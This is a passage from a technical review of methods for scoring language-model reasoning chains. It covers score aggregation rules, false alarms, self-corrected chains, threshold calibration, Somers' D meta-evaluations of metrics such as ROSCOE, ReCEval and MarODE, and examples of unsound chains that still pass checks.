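Several other comparisons found little difference between rules. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, choosing among eight solutions by the last score or by the product gave average accuracies within one percentage point of each other. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which covers reasoning about images, found the geometric mean best or nearly best of five rules, though two others generally did almost as well.

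Such tests check only whether the chosen chain has the right answer, so two rules can score about the same while often choosing different chains. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) applied the product and the geometric mean to identical step scores for 32 solutions per problem. With a scorer from the Qwen family, each rule chose a solution with the right answer on 447 of 500 GSM8K problems. On MATH-500, the product did so on 372 problems and the geometric mean on 369. But the two rules chose different solutions on 121 GSM8K problems and 216 MATH-500 problems. When both solutions have the right answer, answer accuracy can't show which has the better reasoning.

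Zheng also deleted a necessary step from one solution, had the model score the shortened version, put it among the 32 candidates, and recorded whether the choice changed. Deleting a step removes a factor below 1, so the product rises unless the scores of the remaining steps fall enough to offset it. The choice changed more often with the product in all 14 combinations of seven scorers and two benchmarks, by 9.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 8.5 to 10.9). For the Qwen scorer, the difference was only one or two points and could be due to chance. Model-written chains often lack a necessary step, so a rule that can raise a chain's score for a missing step suits them poorly.

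### Length and false alarms

The minimum doesn't fall automatically with length as the product does, but a longer chain gives the scorer more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a scorer wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, and its mistakes on different steps are independent. The probability that it flags at least one of n correct steps is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The program flags 19% of flawless four-step chains and 64% of flawless twenty-step chains. If it compares pairs of steps instead, it flags 85% of flawless twenty-step chains, even with a false alarm rate of only 1% for each of the 190 pairs.

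To raise false alarms on at most 5% of flawless twenty-step chains, the scorer must wrongly flag no more than about 0.26% of correct steps, or 0.027% of harmless pairs of steps. Few if any of the scorers described earlier come close to these rates.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a scorer that misjudges an unusual unit will probably do so at every step that uses it. Its mistakes therefore tend to fall in the same chains. If they always occurred together, the scorer would flag only 5% of flawless chains of any length. If they tend to occur together but don't always, it would flag between 5% and 64% of flawless twenty-step chains, and only a test on real chains can determine the exact rate.

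### Mistakes that the model corrects

Suppose a reasoning model corrects itself in a longer version of the Texas chain:

1. Texas population is 39.53m.
2. California population is 39.24m.
3. Thus Texas has a bigger population.
4. Wait, the Texas figure is 29.53m.
5. So the answer is California.

The final argument is sound, but the chain fails when scored by its lowest-scoring step, because of the mistake in step 1. It also fails a contradiction check, because the correction contradicts that step. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that existing scores were not designed for chains in which a model corrects itself. A model that left its mistake uncorrected would avoid the contradiction and get a better logical consistency score.

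Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, measured the effect on three process reward models. They collected two sets of solutions with correct answers, one without errors and one with errors that the language model had corrected. The table shows how often each reward model accepted the solutions.

| Scorer | No errors | Corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
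| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Yang and colleagues then trained a scorer with two new labelling rules. Under these rules, a step that builds on an earlier mistake is wrong, but a step that corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach is right. In the longer Texas chain, steps 1 and 3 are therefore wrong and the other three are right. On a test set with step labels, the new scorer's F1 was 0.828, compared with 0.768 for the best existing scorer.

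Better labels don't fix the problem with the minimum, though, because step 1 is still wrong. Yang and colleagues instead ranked whole solutions by the score of the last step. That works if the last score reflects the earlier steps. But if it measures only whether the last step follows from the previous one, the original Texas chain gets 0.98.

Rejecting every chain in which the model reverses earlier work can discard many correct ones. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) studied 6,000 chains that Qwen3-8B wrote for AIME problems. The median chain had 330 segments for the 2024 problems, which makes more than 54,000 pairs of segments, and 405 for the 2025 problems. The same model rated how seriously each segment reconsidered earlier work. At medium levels of severity, 77% to 96% of the chains with right answers contained at least one reversal, compared with 98%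 to almost 100% of the chains with wrong answers.

The timing of the reversals was more informative. For the 2024 problems, at the lower of the two medium levels, the first reversal typically came after about 2,000 words in chains with right answers and about 3,000 words in chains with wrong answers. Near the end of the chain, reversals were roughly four to six times as common in the wrong-answer chains, and they tended to come in clusters. These patterns are signs of a wrong answer, but they aren't evidence that a particular inference is bad.

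### Tracking the statements still in force

A program could instead record which statements the model has withdrawn. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) takes a small step in this direction. Its judge counts backtracking, where the model detects its own error, separately from unresolved contradictions.

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a full record of which statements depend on which, though for conversations instead of single chains. A language model identifies what each message does, such as reporting an observation or revising a claim. A program then updates the record and labels each statement active, weakened, abandoned or resolved. A new statement passes only if everything it depends on, directly or indirectly, is active or resolved.

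In the longer Texas chain, step 4 would change the status of step 1 to "abandoned". The program would follow the links and find that step 3 had lost its support, while the California figure was unaffected. The answer rests on steps 2 and 4, neither of which has been abandoned. A scorer could then take the minimum score over those two steps and report the withdrawn mistake separately.

One test of the map used 64 scenarios with known links, in which the program had to find every step that depended on a withdrawn premise. It was right in all 64 when it followed the links to the end, but in 13 when it looked one link ahead. GPT-4o also got all 64 right without the map when it received just the relevant chain of about 550 tokens, so the map's advantage there is speed and cost. The map did improve accuracy on ReviseQA, which repeatedly edits the facts behind a conclusion. GPT-4o answered correctly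 after all seven edits in 16% of cases from the raw text, 24% with a search over the text and 35% with the map.

These results are for question answering, so they don't show how well the map would work for scoring a chain. The map's weak point is the model that reads the messages. On a 13-message debugging conversation, the best model tested had an F1 of 0.91 at identifying what the messages did, but a small one had only 0.59. If the model missed the correction in step 4, the program would continue to treat the false figure as valid.

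### Setting a threshold

A score of 0.74 is hard to interpret without a threshold for acceptable scores, and a threshold that works on one kind of chain can fail on another. In the test of ROSCOE's similarity score mentioned earlier, a threshold of about 0.95 worked for EntailmentBank, a set of science explanations, but nearly every chain in EQASC, a set of explanations for commonsense questions, fell below it. Golovneva and colleagues found that, within each dataset, the chains with repeated steps still scored visibly lower than the originals.

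A rank correlation calculated within each dataset can't reveal this drift, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Golovneva and colleagues also saw the drift in older scores for generated text, so it is not unique to ROSCOE.

The threshold also depends on the rule for combining scores. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) combines two assessments to rate each action of an agent that operates a computer screen. Multiplying the assessments and averaging them gave the same accuracy, but the threshold had to be 0.5 for the product and 0.8 for the average. In LogicTrack, Hu and colleagues set one threshold for the new step's score and another for the running average. The model may continue only if both are met, which guards against a single bad step as well as a series of mediocre ones.

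The remedy for drift is to calibrate the threshold on labelled chains from the intended use. These should come from the same model and the same kind of question, and the program should split and score them exactly as it will later. People first decide whether a corrected mistake counts as a flaw, then label each chain as flawed or flawless. If the sample contains 199 flawless chains and the aim is to flag at most 5% of flawless chains, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score among the 199. A new flawless chain from the same source then has at most a 10 in 200 chance of scoring below the threshold.

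This procedure uses the scores of whole chains, so it doesn't need to assume that the scorer's mistakes are independent. However, it averages over chains of different lengths, so long chains may still cause more than their share of false alarms. A user with enough data can set a separate threshold for each range of lengths. Measuring how many flawed chains the threshold catches requires a second labelled sample. Estimates from small samples are imprecise. If a program flags 5 of 100 flawless chains, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. A new model, judge or splitting rule requires a new calibration.

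### Keeping factual and logical scores apart

The minimum of 0.03 for the Texas chain doesn't show whether the error is factual or logical. If the chain gave the correct figures but drew the wrong conclusion from them, its scores might be 0.98, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.98, and the minimum would be the same. Taking separate minimums for the factual and logical scores distinguishes the two cases. The original chain has a factual score of 0.03 and a logical score of 0.98, so it needs a better source of facts. The altered chain needs better reasoning, since its factual score is 0.97 and its logical score is 0.03.

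With equal weights, a weighted average gives the two chains nearly the same score, 0.505 and 0.50. It also lets a high score make up for a low one. LogicTrack's step score does this too, because it is a weighted sum of one number for the premises and one for the inference. With equal weights, a valid inference from an unacceptable premise and an invalid inference from good premises both score 0.5.

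The two scores can also differ in reliability. Lee and Hockenmaier found that how well several models judged the facts in REVEAL was only weakly related to how well they judged the logic. An NLI model did well on facts but was more than 10 percentage points behind prompted language models on logic. Averaging its two scores would mix a fairly good measurement with a poor one.

Factual and logical scores need to be calibrated before they are combined into a single number, because 0.9 from an embedding model and 0.9 from an NLI model don't mean the same thing. Requiring a chain to pass a separate threshold on each score is safer than adding the scores, because with thresholds good logic can't make up for a false premise. Reporting the scores separately also allows logic to be marked "not applicable" when a chain only lists facts and has no inferences to judge. That describes the chain's logic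 better than a perfect score, which RQEval gives to a one-sentence answer.

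## Testing a score against human labels

If a score ranks flawed chains as highly as flawless ones, no threshold can separate them. Researchers test how well a score separates them by comparing it with human labels for the same chains, or with errors that the researchers inserted on purpose. They call such a test a meta-evaluation. Most of the results below are values of Somers' D.

### Somers' D

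Suppose people have labelled each chain as flawed or unflawed. Somers' D looks at every pair of one unflawed and one flawed chain. A pair is in the right order if the unflawed chain has the higher score. With C pairs in the right order, W in the wrong order and P pairs in all,

D = (C − W)/P

Pairs with equal scores count toward P but not toward C or W. D is 1 if every unflawed chain outscores every flawed one, 0 if right and wrong orderings are equally common, and −1 if every flawed chain outscores every unflawed one.

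Suppose four unflawed chains score 0.99, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.70, and three flawed ones score 0.96, 0.80 and 0.30. The 0.96 is the self-consistency score of the Texas chain from earlier. Pairing each unflawed chain with each flawed one gives 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. Three pairs are in the wrong order, because the Texas chain scores higher than the unflawed chains at 0.90 and 0.70, and the flawed chain at 0.80 scores higher than the unflawed one at 0.70. The other nine are in the right order, so D = (9 − 3)/12 = 0.5.

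Golovneva and colleagues write the same quantity as D(Y|X) = τ(X, Y)/τ(X, X), where X is the label, Y is the score and τ is Kendall's rank correlation. Kendall's τ divides C − W by the total number of pairs. Seven chains make 21 pairs, but in nine of these both chains have the same label, so there is no right or wrong order for them. A perfect score would therefore have a τ of 12/21, or 0.57. Dividing by τ(X, X), which is also 12/21, raises this to 1.

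For a yes-or-no label, D is also a rescaled version of a more familiar measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve shows, for every possible threshold, the share of flawed chains that the score catches against the share of unflawed chains that it wrongly flags. The area under it equals the probability that a random unflawed chain outscores a random flawed one, with ties counted as half. If T pairs are tied, then C + W + T = P and

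2·AUC − 1 = 2(C + T/2)/P − 1 = (C − W)/P = D

In the example, AUC is 9/12 = 0.75, so D = 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. The conversion makes small values of D easier to interpret. If there are no ties, a D of 0.2 means that the score orders 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Inserted errors and real ones

Golovneva and colleagues tested ROSCOE on correct chains from existing datasets, after inserting 12 kinds of error, such as a repeated step or a changed number, into half of them. They also tested it on the model-written chains that their five expert annotators had labelled. For each dataset, the table gives the highest D that any ROSCOE score reached and the highest D that either of its two logical scores reached. The logical scores use an NLI model to check for contradictions.

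| Dataset | Errors | Best of all scores | Best logical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | Inserted | 0.955 | 0.917 |
| MATH | Inserted | 0.949 | 0.331 |
| AQUA | Inserted | 0.991 | 0.424 |
| ProofWriter | Inserted | 0.788 | 0.289 |
| EQASC | Inserted | 1.000 | 0.793 |
| ASDIV | Inserted | 0.879 | 0.771 |
| DROP | Human labels | 0.824 | 0.584 |
| GSM8K | Human labels | 0.638 | 0.345 |
| e-SNLI | Human labels | 0.799 | 0.531 |
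| COSMOS-QA | Human labels | 0.658 | 0.444 |
| SemEval | Human labels | 0.535 | 0.372 |

The best results are near 0.9 or above on five of the six datasets with inserted errors, but only between 0.54 and 0.82 on the human-labelled ones. Each figure is the maximum across several scores and several kinds of error. The 1.000 on EQASC came from scores for repetition, which caught every chain with a duplicated step. The best result on ProofWriter came from the group of scores for fluent, grammatical language.

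Taking the highest of several correlations can make even a useless score look promising. Two logical scores and nine error types give 18 correlations. If none of them were real and all were independent, there would still be a 60% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% significance test (1 − 0.95¹⁸). Golovneva and colleagues left out correlations that failed this test before they took the maximum. That removes some noise, but also the weak results readers need to judge how the score usually performs.

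Prasad and colleagues reused the human labels for GSM8K and DROP to test ReCEval, and reported a separate result for each type of error. The labels also include a graded rating of each chain's overall quality. For a graded label, D counts only pairs of chains with different grades.

| Score | GSM8K, overall quality | GSM8K, logical errors | DROP, overall quality | DROP, logical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
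| ROSCOE, logical scores | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| ReCEval, correctness scores | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

On DROP, ROSCOE's logical scores had a D of almost zero for logical errors, so the 0.584 in the earlier table probably reflects some other kind of error. DROP is also a poor test of agreement between steps, because fewer than 20% of its chains have more than one step, and ROSCOE's self-consistency score has nothing to compare in a single-step chain.

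ReCEval's best D for overall quality was 0.36, which means that it put about 68% of the untied pairs in the right order. This figure is also a maximum, because Prasad and colleagues computed D for each variant of their score and reported the highest. ReCEval did much better on two types of error inserted into EntailmentBank, with a D of 0.89 for irrelevant conclusions and 0.88 for conclusions with an added "not", but its D was only 0.39 for a third type, a swap.

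The figures for rare errors need special care because they may be based on very few chains. ROSCOE's logical scores had a D of 0.98 for repetition on GSM8K, compared with 0.22 for logical errors, but the annotators found repetition in only ten chains across all five datasets. If just one GSM8K chain contained repetition, a D of 0.98 would mean only that this chain scored below 99% of the rest.

### MarODE and tests by other groups

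*Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty, 2026) found much weaker results for the older scores. It also introduced a new score, MarODE, which averages three parts.

The first part measures coherence. A program takes random walks among the steps of a chain and moves more often between steps with similar embeddings. The score is the share of moves that go to a neighbouring step. The second part combines a penalty for repeated words with a "belief" p that starts at 0.5 and changes from step to step:

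dp/dt = ρ(S − 0.5)p(1 − p), where S = (e − c + 1)/2

Here e and c are an NLI model's probabilities that the previous step entails or contradicts the current one, and ρ sets the speed of change. The third part checks each step against the most similar sentence in a set of evidence.

In the Texas chain, the first two moves between neighbouring steps are neutral, so S is 0.5 and p does not change. Only the last step follows from the one before it. With ρ = 1 and one unit of time per step, p ends at about 0.62. It would end at the same value if the Texas figure were right and the conclusion named California, so the belief calculation can't detect the false figure.

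For the human test, three experts judged 150 chains from each of four datasets. The table gives Somers' D. ROSCOE's row shows the result for the average of its scores, and the language-model judge is Prometheus 2, which is open and has 7 billion parameters.

| Score | EntailmentBank | ProofWriter | GSM8K | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE | −0.01 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.09 |
| ReCEval | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
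| Language-model judge | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MarODE | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Most of the older scores are near zero, and the exceptions differ from one dataset to the next. ReCEval is 0.03 higher than MarODE on StrategyQA, but a gap that small means little with 150 chains. MarODE is the only score clearly above zero on all four datasets, though its best result still corresponds to ordering only about 67% of pairs correctly.

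This does not show that the earlier results for ROSCOE and ReCEval were wrong, because they came from different chains and labels. Golovneva and colleagues had experts look for specific errors in chains written by GPT-3 and similar models. Nandi and colleagues describe their human-judged chains as high-quality reference data, and their experts considered clarity, repetition, grounding and flow of the argument as well as logic. If few of these chains contained real errors, the ranking would depend largely on how well written people thought the chains were, which ROSCOE's logical scores don't try to measure. Nandi and colleagues also ran all the scores with the same general-purpose embedding model instead of the one Golovneva and colleagues had trained for ROSCOE.

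In a second test, Nandi and colleagues made between zero and six alterations to each of many thousands of model-written chains and subtracted 0.1 from the chain's quality label for each alteration. MarODE's D was between 0.24 and 0.29, ROSCOE's was between 0.06 and 0.10, and ReCEval's and the judge's were never above 0.06. The paper's headline figure, an improvement of "over 250%", is relative to ROSCOE's small values. MarODE put about 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with about 54% for ROSCOE.

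The coherence part contributed most to this result, but it measures only whether neighbouring steps are about similar things. MarODE's lead is therefore weak evidence that it detects bad inferences. Nandi and colleagues also tested their own score on alterations they had designed, as Golovneva and colleagues had. The judge they compared MarODE with is small, so its near-zero scores are little evidence about current frontier models.

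ReCEval also did badly on chains for coding tasks. In *Beyond Output Correctness*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 732 such chains from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, and experts labelled each one correct or incorrect. They compared six existing methods with their own, VERA, which lets a judge search the web before grading a chain and deducts points if the chain is overconfident about an ambiguous task. The table gives Somers' D for four of the seven methods.

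| Method | Writing code (CoderEval) | Fixing code (SWE-bench) | Summarising code (ClassEval) | Finding bugs (DebugBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCEval | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| SocREval | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Plain judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.09 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| VERA (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The same table lists the AUC beside each D, so readers can check the conversion. ReCEval's AUC on CoderEval is 0.5627, and 2 × 0.5627 − 1 = 0.1254, which matches the reported D of 0.1255 apart from rounding.

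Li and colleagues examined 1,069 cases in which ReCEval, SocREval or a third method, CaSE, disagreed with the experts. Two thirds were missed errors and one third were false alarms, but the balance differed between methods. ReCEval's language models were trained on ordinary prose and often misread statements about code, and 91% of the resulting disagreements were false alarms. SocREval has GPT-4 produce its own reference and compare the chain with it. When the reference contained the same mistake as the chain, SocREval missed the mistake, and 97% of the disagreements with this cause were missed errors. GPT-5.2 diagnosed the causes, and human reviewers accepted 61 of the 65 diagnoses they checked.

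Without searching for evidence, VERA's D on SWE-bench fell from 0.28 to −0.04. But only 21 of the 111 SWE-bench chains were correct, and with so few, a useless score would have a D above 0.28 or below −0.28 about one time in twenty. Li and colleagues also designed VERA after studying other methods' mistakes on the same chains, an advantage it would not have on new ones.

Li and colleagues also report how well each method predicts whether the final code is correct. On CoderEval, all seven methods have the same D for the code as for the reasoning, to four decimal places. This would happen if the two sets of labels were identical, in which case the CoderEval column doesn't show whether a method can recognise bad reasoning that leads to working code.

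### Verifiers on REVEAL

The tests on REVEAL, which Jacovi and colleagues published in 2024, evaluate single steps and check facts and logic separately. The models tested are now old, but the results explain why many later researchers stopped relying on NLI models to check logic. The measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class.

| Verifier | Facts, supported or not | Facts, three classes | Logic |
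|---|---|---|---|
| T5 NLI model (11B) | 88.4 | 55.0 | 47.3 |
| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 70.7 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 85.1 | 66.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 51.3 | 59.4 |
| Flan-UL2-20B | 65.2 | 50.4 | 59.4 |

The NLI model was much smaller than PaLM-2-L, but it was the best at deciding whether a paragraph supported a step. It fell well behind when it also had to separate contradicted steps from merely unsupported ones.

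On logic, the NLI model scored 47.3, only slightly better than a program that labels every step "correct" without reading it. Jacovi and colleagues report an 80:20 ratio of correct to incorrect logic steps, so this program has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1 for correct steps. Its F1 is 2 × 0.8/1.8 = 0.89 for correct steps and 0 for incorrect ones, which averages to 0.44, or 44 on the table's scale. Unlike this program, which accepts every incorrect step, the NLI model tended to reject valid steps.

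Jacovi and colleagues conclude that training on simple factual claims does not prepare a model for longer logical structures. Lee and Hockenmaier question whether ready-made NLI models, which both ROSCOE and ReCEval depend on, are suitable for judging validity at all.

The researchers also had models judge whether a whole chain was correct. In one version, the model read the question, the chain and the evidence, and gave a single verdict. In the other, it judged each step separately, and a program rejected the chain if any step failed. Judging steps separately raised PaLM-2-L's macro-F1 from 61.9 to 76.4 and GPT-3's from 35.6 to 71.9.

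Some of that gain depends on the share of flawed chains, which was about 80%. Always answering "incorrect" would therefore score 44, and every model except PaLM-2-L scored lower than that with its single verdicts. Rejecting a chain for any failed step makes a verifier stricter, which helps only when most chains are flawed.

### Tests of current models

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to REVEAL. Its test set has 437 chains with 2,044 steps, written by ten models that had to answer from a supplied text. Annotators labelled a step "faithful" if the text supported it or if it followed validly from the text, so the label combines factual and logical consistency. Two people labelled each chain, and a fifth annotator with research experience settled their disagreements. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.82.

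The benchmark separates the two kinds of error by type of question. Nearly all the errors on questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia passages involve misused evidence, while nearly all those on questions from logical reasoning exams are bad inferences. The table gives F1 for judging whether a step is faithful, averaged over two datasets of each type.

| Judge | Wikipedia questions | Reasoning exams | Average |
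|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 79.3 | 83.6 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 75.6 | 78.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.3 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.7 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.2 | 37.3 | 45.8 |

In this test, logic is no longer consistently harder to judge than facts. Gemini-3.1-Pro did better on the reasoning exams, GPT-5.4 did worse on them, and two of the open models did equally well on both. Of the five models, only the small, older Llama did much worse on the exams, by about 17 points, compared with the NLI model's 41-point gap between facts and logic on REVEAL. Extra training on 6,915 chains labelled by other models raised Llama's average to 66.0, but it was still much weaker on the exams.

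The two benchmarks' figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers selected chains in opposite ways. Jacovi and colleagues set aside the chains that people found hard to agree on. Pham and colleagues had three language models label a large pool of chains, then chose test chains on which the models disagreed. Whenever models disagree about a step, at least one of them is wrong, so this selection favours chains on which these models make mistakes. The test is therefore harder than a random sample would be, and it is unfair to Qwen3.5-27B, which was one of the three models.

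In GRACE, judging one step at a time did not reliably help. Gemma-4-31B scored 77.5 when it labelled all the steps in a single pass and 67.3 when it labelled them one by one, without seeing the later steps. Qwen3.5-27B scored 74.6 in a single pass and 75.6 one by one. This doesn't contradict the result on REVEAL, which compared step-by-step judging with one verdict for the whole chain, because both methods in GRACE label every step.

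The prompt's content mattered more consistently. When Pham and colleagues removed the list of error types from the prompt, Gemma's average fell from 77.5 to 68.8 and Qwen's from 74.6 to 68.7. Even with the list, naming the type of error was harder than detecting the error. Gemini-3.1-Pro's macro-F1 for naming the type was 72.1, and GPT-5.4's was 58.4.

For mathematics, the comparable tests are ProcessBench and its successors. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) notes that most reasoning chains in the early benchmarks are elementary. It also notes that newer collections of graded proofs still need human labels, because proofs in ordinary language are hard to verify and judging them is often subjective.

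### Noisy labels and rare errors

A score cannot agree with human labels more closely than the labels agree with the truth. Annotators agreed moderately on REVEAL's labels, so some of a verifier's apparent mistakes there are probably mistakes in the labels.

The damage is greatest when flawed chains are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 chains are really flawed and annotators mislabel 5% of each group. They label 95 of the flawed chains correctly, but also mark 45 of the 900 flawless ones as flawed. Almost a third of the 140 chains labelled "flawed" are then fine. If a is the share of chains labelled "flawed" that really are flawed, and b is the share of chains labelled "unflawed" that really are unflawed, the measured value is

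D(measured) = D(true) × (a + b − 1)

Here a is 0.68 and b is 0.99, so even a perfect score would have a D of only 0.67. The table gives this ceiling for other cases.

| Share of chains really flawed | 5% of labels wrong | 10% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| One in ten | 0.67 | 0.49 |

A D of 0.4 could thus come from a mediocre score or from a good score tested against bad labels. The formula assumes that annotators make mistakes at random. If they miss the same subtle errors as the program, the measured D will be too high instead.

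Narrow questions reduce this problem. LogicScore's completeness verdicts closely matched people's, but the question was only whether a path of linked facts existed, which is easier to settle than whether an argument is good.

Rare errors also leave a lot to chance. For a useless score without ties, the standard error of D with m flawed and n unflawed chains is

√[(m + n + 1)/(3mn)]

With 100 flawed and 100 unflawed chains, the standard error is 0.08, so D will usually fall between −0.16 and 0.16. With 10 flawed and 190 unflawed chains, the same total, the standard error is 0.19, and D can easily reach 0.37 by chance. Adding unflawed chains barely reduces this error, so researchers need more flawed ones.

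An uneven balance of correct and incorrect chains affects D less than it affects some other measures. One of these is the area under the precision-recall curve, which Li and colleagues also report. A random score gets an area roughly equal to the share of correct chains in the data. On the code summaries, 81% of the chains were correct and ReCEval scored 0.82 on this measure, while its D on the same chains was −0.02.

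### Artificial errors

Researchers insert errors to get as many flawed chains as they want, labeled automatically. But the score may learn to detect, or happen to detect, artifacts of the insertion. A randomly swapped number or a sentence from another topic is often easier to spot than a plausible mistake by a model.

Golovneva and colleagues trained ROSCOE's embedding model on the same kinds of alteration that they later used in the test. On ASDIV, a set of one-step arithmetic problems, this training raised the best D among the alignment scores, which compare steps with the source, from 0.515 to 0.879. On all five datasets of human-labelled chains, however, the trained model did worse than a general-purpose embedding model.

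The choice of alterations can affect the result as much as the choice of score. ROSCOE's logical scores reached 0.917 on EntailmentBank in their developers' test. Prasad and colleagues inserted errors into the intermediate conclusions of chains from the same dataset, to make the errors more realistic. The logical scores then had a D of 0.82 for an added "not", but 0.20 for irrelevant conclusions and 0.16 for swaps. An NLI model that looks for contradictions should detect an added "not", so the high value confirms that the program works as intended, but it does not show how often real chains fail in that way.

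Inserted errors are still useful for finding the kinds of errors that a score misses. A score that misses a reversed conclusion in a four-sentence chain is unlikely to catch a subtler error. But a score that does well on inserted errors also has to be tested against human labels of a model's own mistakes.

### Selective reporting

Nearly all the results above come from researchers testing their own method, and in each of those studies that method did best in most comparisons. On GSM8K, ReCEval had a D of 0.36 in its developers' test and 0.05 in the test by Nandi and colleagues. Different chains and labels account for some of the gap. The choice of variant may also contribute, because Prasad and colleagues reported the best variant, while Li and colleagues, who also found low values, averaged ReCEval's three main scores into one.

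Developers can favour their own score without intending to, because they naturally choose data that suit its purpose, keep adjusting it until it works on those data, and run older methods with default settings. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) describes the same pattern for automatic scores of generated text in general. It reports that developers validate their scores on different tasks, with different correlation measures and with human judgements of differing quality. Later studies of the same scores have often found inconsistent correlations with human judgement, or none.

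The most reliable evidence comes from a test by people with no stake in the score, on reasoning chains that its developers never used. If only the developers have tested the score, their full table of results is more informative than the best result alone.

### What a trustworthy report includes

A paper that tests a score against human labels should state which models wrote the reasoning chains, what kind of question the chains answer, how long they are, and how many are flawed. A result for four-sentence answers about Wikipedia facts is weak evidence of how the score would perform on a 300-step proof. The paper should also define a flaw, and state whether the definition includes mistakes that are later corrected and steps based on an earlier error. It should give the number of annotators, how closely they agreed before any discussion, and how many chains the researchers discarded.

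The main result should use one version of the score and one label, both chosen before the test, and include an interval that shows its uncertainty. Factual and logical errors need separate figures. The report should also include results for any other variants or error types the researchers tried, including results that were not significant.

Someone who wants to use the score to accept or reject chains needs to know not only D but also the share of flawed chains that the score catches and the share of flawless ones that it wrongly flags, at a threshold fixed on other data. Simple comparisons help put these numbers in context and should include a program that accepts everything, one that looks only at the length of the chain, and a current language model with a plain prompt.

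Here is an invented example of a reported result for a program's logical score. Two experts labelled 400 chains by one model, and 120 contained a bad inference. D was 0.42, with a 95% interval from 0.31 to 0.53. At the threshold chosen beforehand, the program flagged 40% of the flawed chains and 10% of the others. These figures imply that it flagged 48 flawed chains and 28 flawless ones, so 63% of its warnings were right. It missed the other 72 flawed chains, which make up 22% of the 324 chains it accepted, compared with 30% of all the chains before the check.

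## Why a chain can score well and still be unsound

A chain is sound if its premises are true and its inferences are valid. Each kind of score tests only part of this.

| Kind of score | Are the premises true? | Do the inferences follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a source | Only where the source covers them and is right | Not tested |
| Contradiction between steps | Not tested | Finds conflicts, but not unsupported conclusions |
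| Entailment between steps | Not tested | Yes, as far as the model recognises valid inferences |
| Solver or proof assistant | Not tested | Yes, if the formulas match the text |
| Linked facts or answer recovery | Not tested | Tests only whether the chain leads to the answer |
| Language-model judge or process reward model | Partly | Partly |

A factual score and a logical score together cover most of what soundness requires, but a bad chain can still pass both.

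### Four chains that can pass

Suppose the source is an encyclopaedia page about Texas, and a model writes: "Texas has 29.53m people. California has 19.24m people. Thus Texas has more people." The California figure is twenty million too low. The page does not mention California, so a contradiction check detects no error, and the conclusion follows from the two figures. An entailment check would reject the false figure, but it would also reject the true one, 39.24m.

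A chain can also leave out the step that contains the mistake. Suppose a question gives the true populations of Texas and California, says that Texas gains half a million people a year while California's population stays the same, and asks whether Texas will have more people within 15 years. A model writes, "Texas is 9.71m behind. It gains 0.5m a year. So it will pass California within 15 years." Both figures are right, and the only calculation shown is correct, but the chain skips the division 9.71/0.5, which gives 19.4 years. A careful judge would do the division, while a lenient one would treat it as a detail for the reader to fill in. Checkers need some of that leniency because good writers skip steps too.

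Judges do miss such gaps in real proofs. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how language models grade university mathematics, experts gave half marks to proofs that relied on a graph being connected without stating this assumption, but the language models did not penalise the omission properly. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof that people graded 1 out of 7. GPT-5 Mini gave it 2.94 on average over 16 attempts with a bare prompt, but 7 every time with a fuller prompt that included a rubric. It labelled an inequality in the proof "asserted without clear derivation" with the bare prompt, but "clear and valid" with the fuller one.

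Rubrics often help graders. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader without a reference solution or marking scheme gave weak proofs 1.7 points too many on average. Of the 20 largest grading disagreements, 80% involved proofs that had a sophisticated presentation but contained a fundamental logical error.

A word can change its meaning partway through a chain, which logicians call equivocation. For example: "A bigger state has at least as many seats in the House of Representatives as a smaller one. Texas is bigger than California. So Texas has at least as many seats as California." The first sentence is true if "bigger" means having more people, and the second is true if it means covering more land. The conclusion is false, because Texas has 38 seats and California has 52. An entailment model may still pass the argument, because an encyclopaedia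 would support both premises and the wording has a valid form. A solver will also pass it if the translator uses one symbol for both meanings. Replacing "bigger" with "has more people" or "covers more land" exposes the fault, but a program that rewrites steps to stand alone mainly by replacing pronouns would leave "bigger" unchanged.

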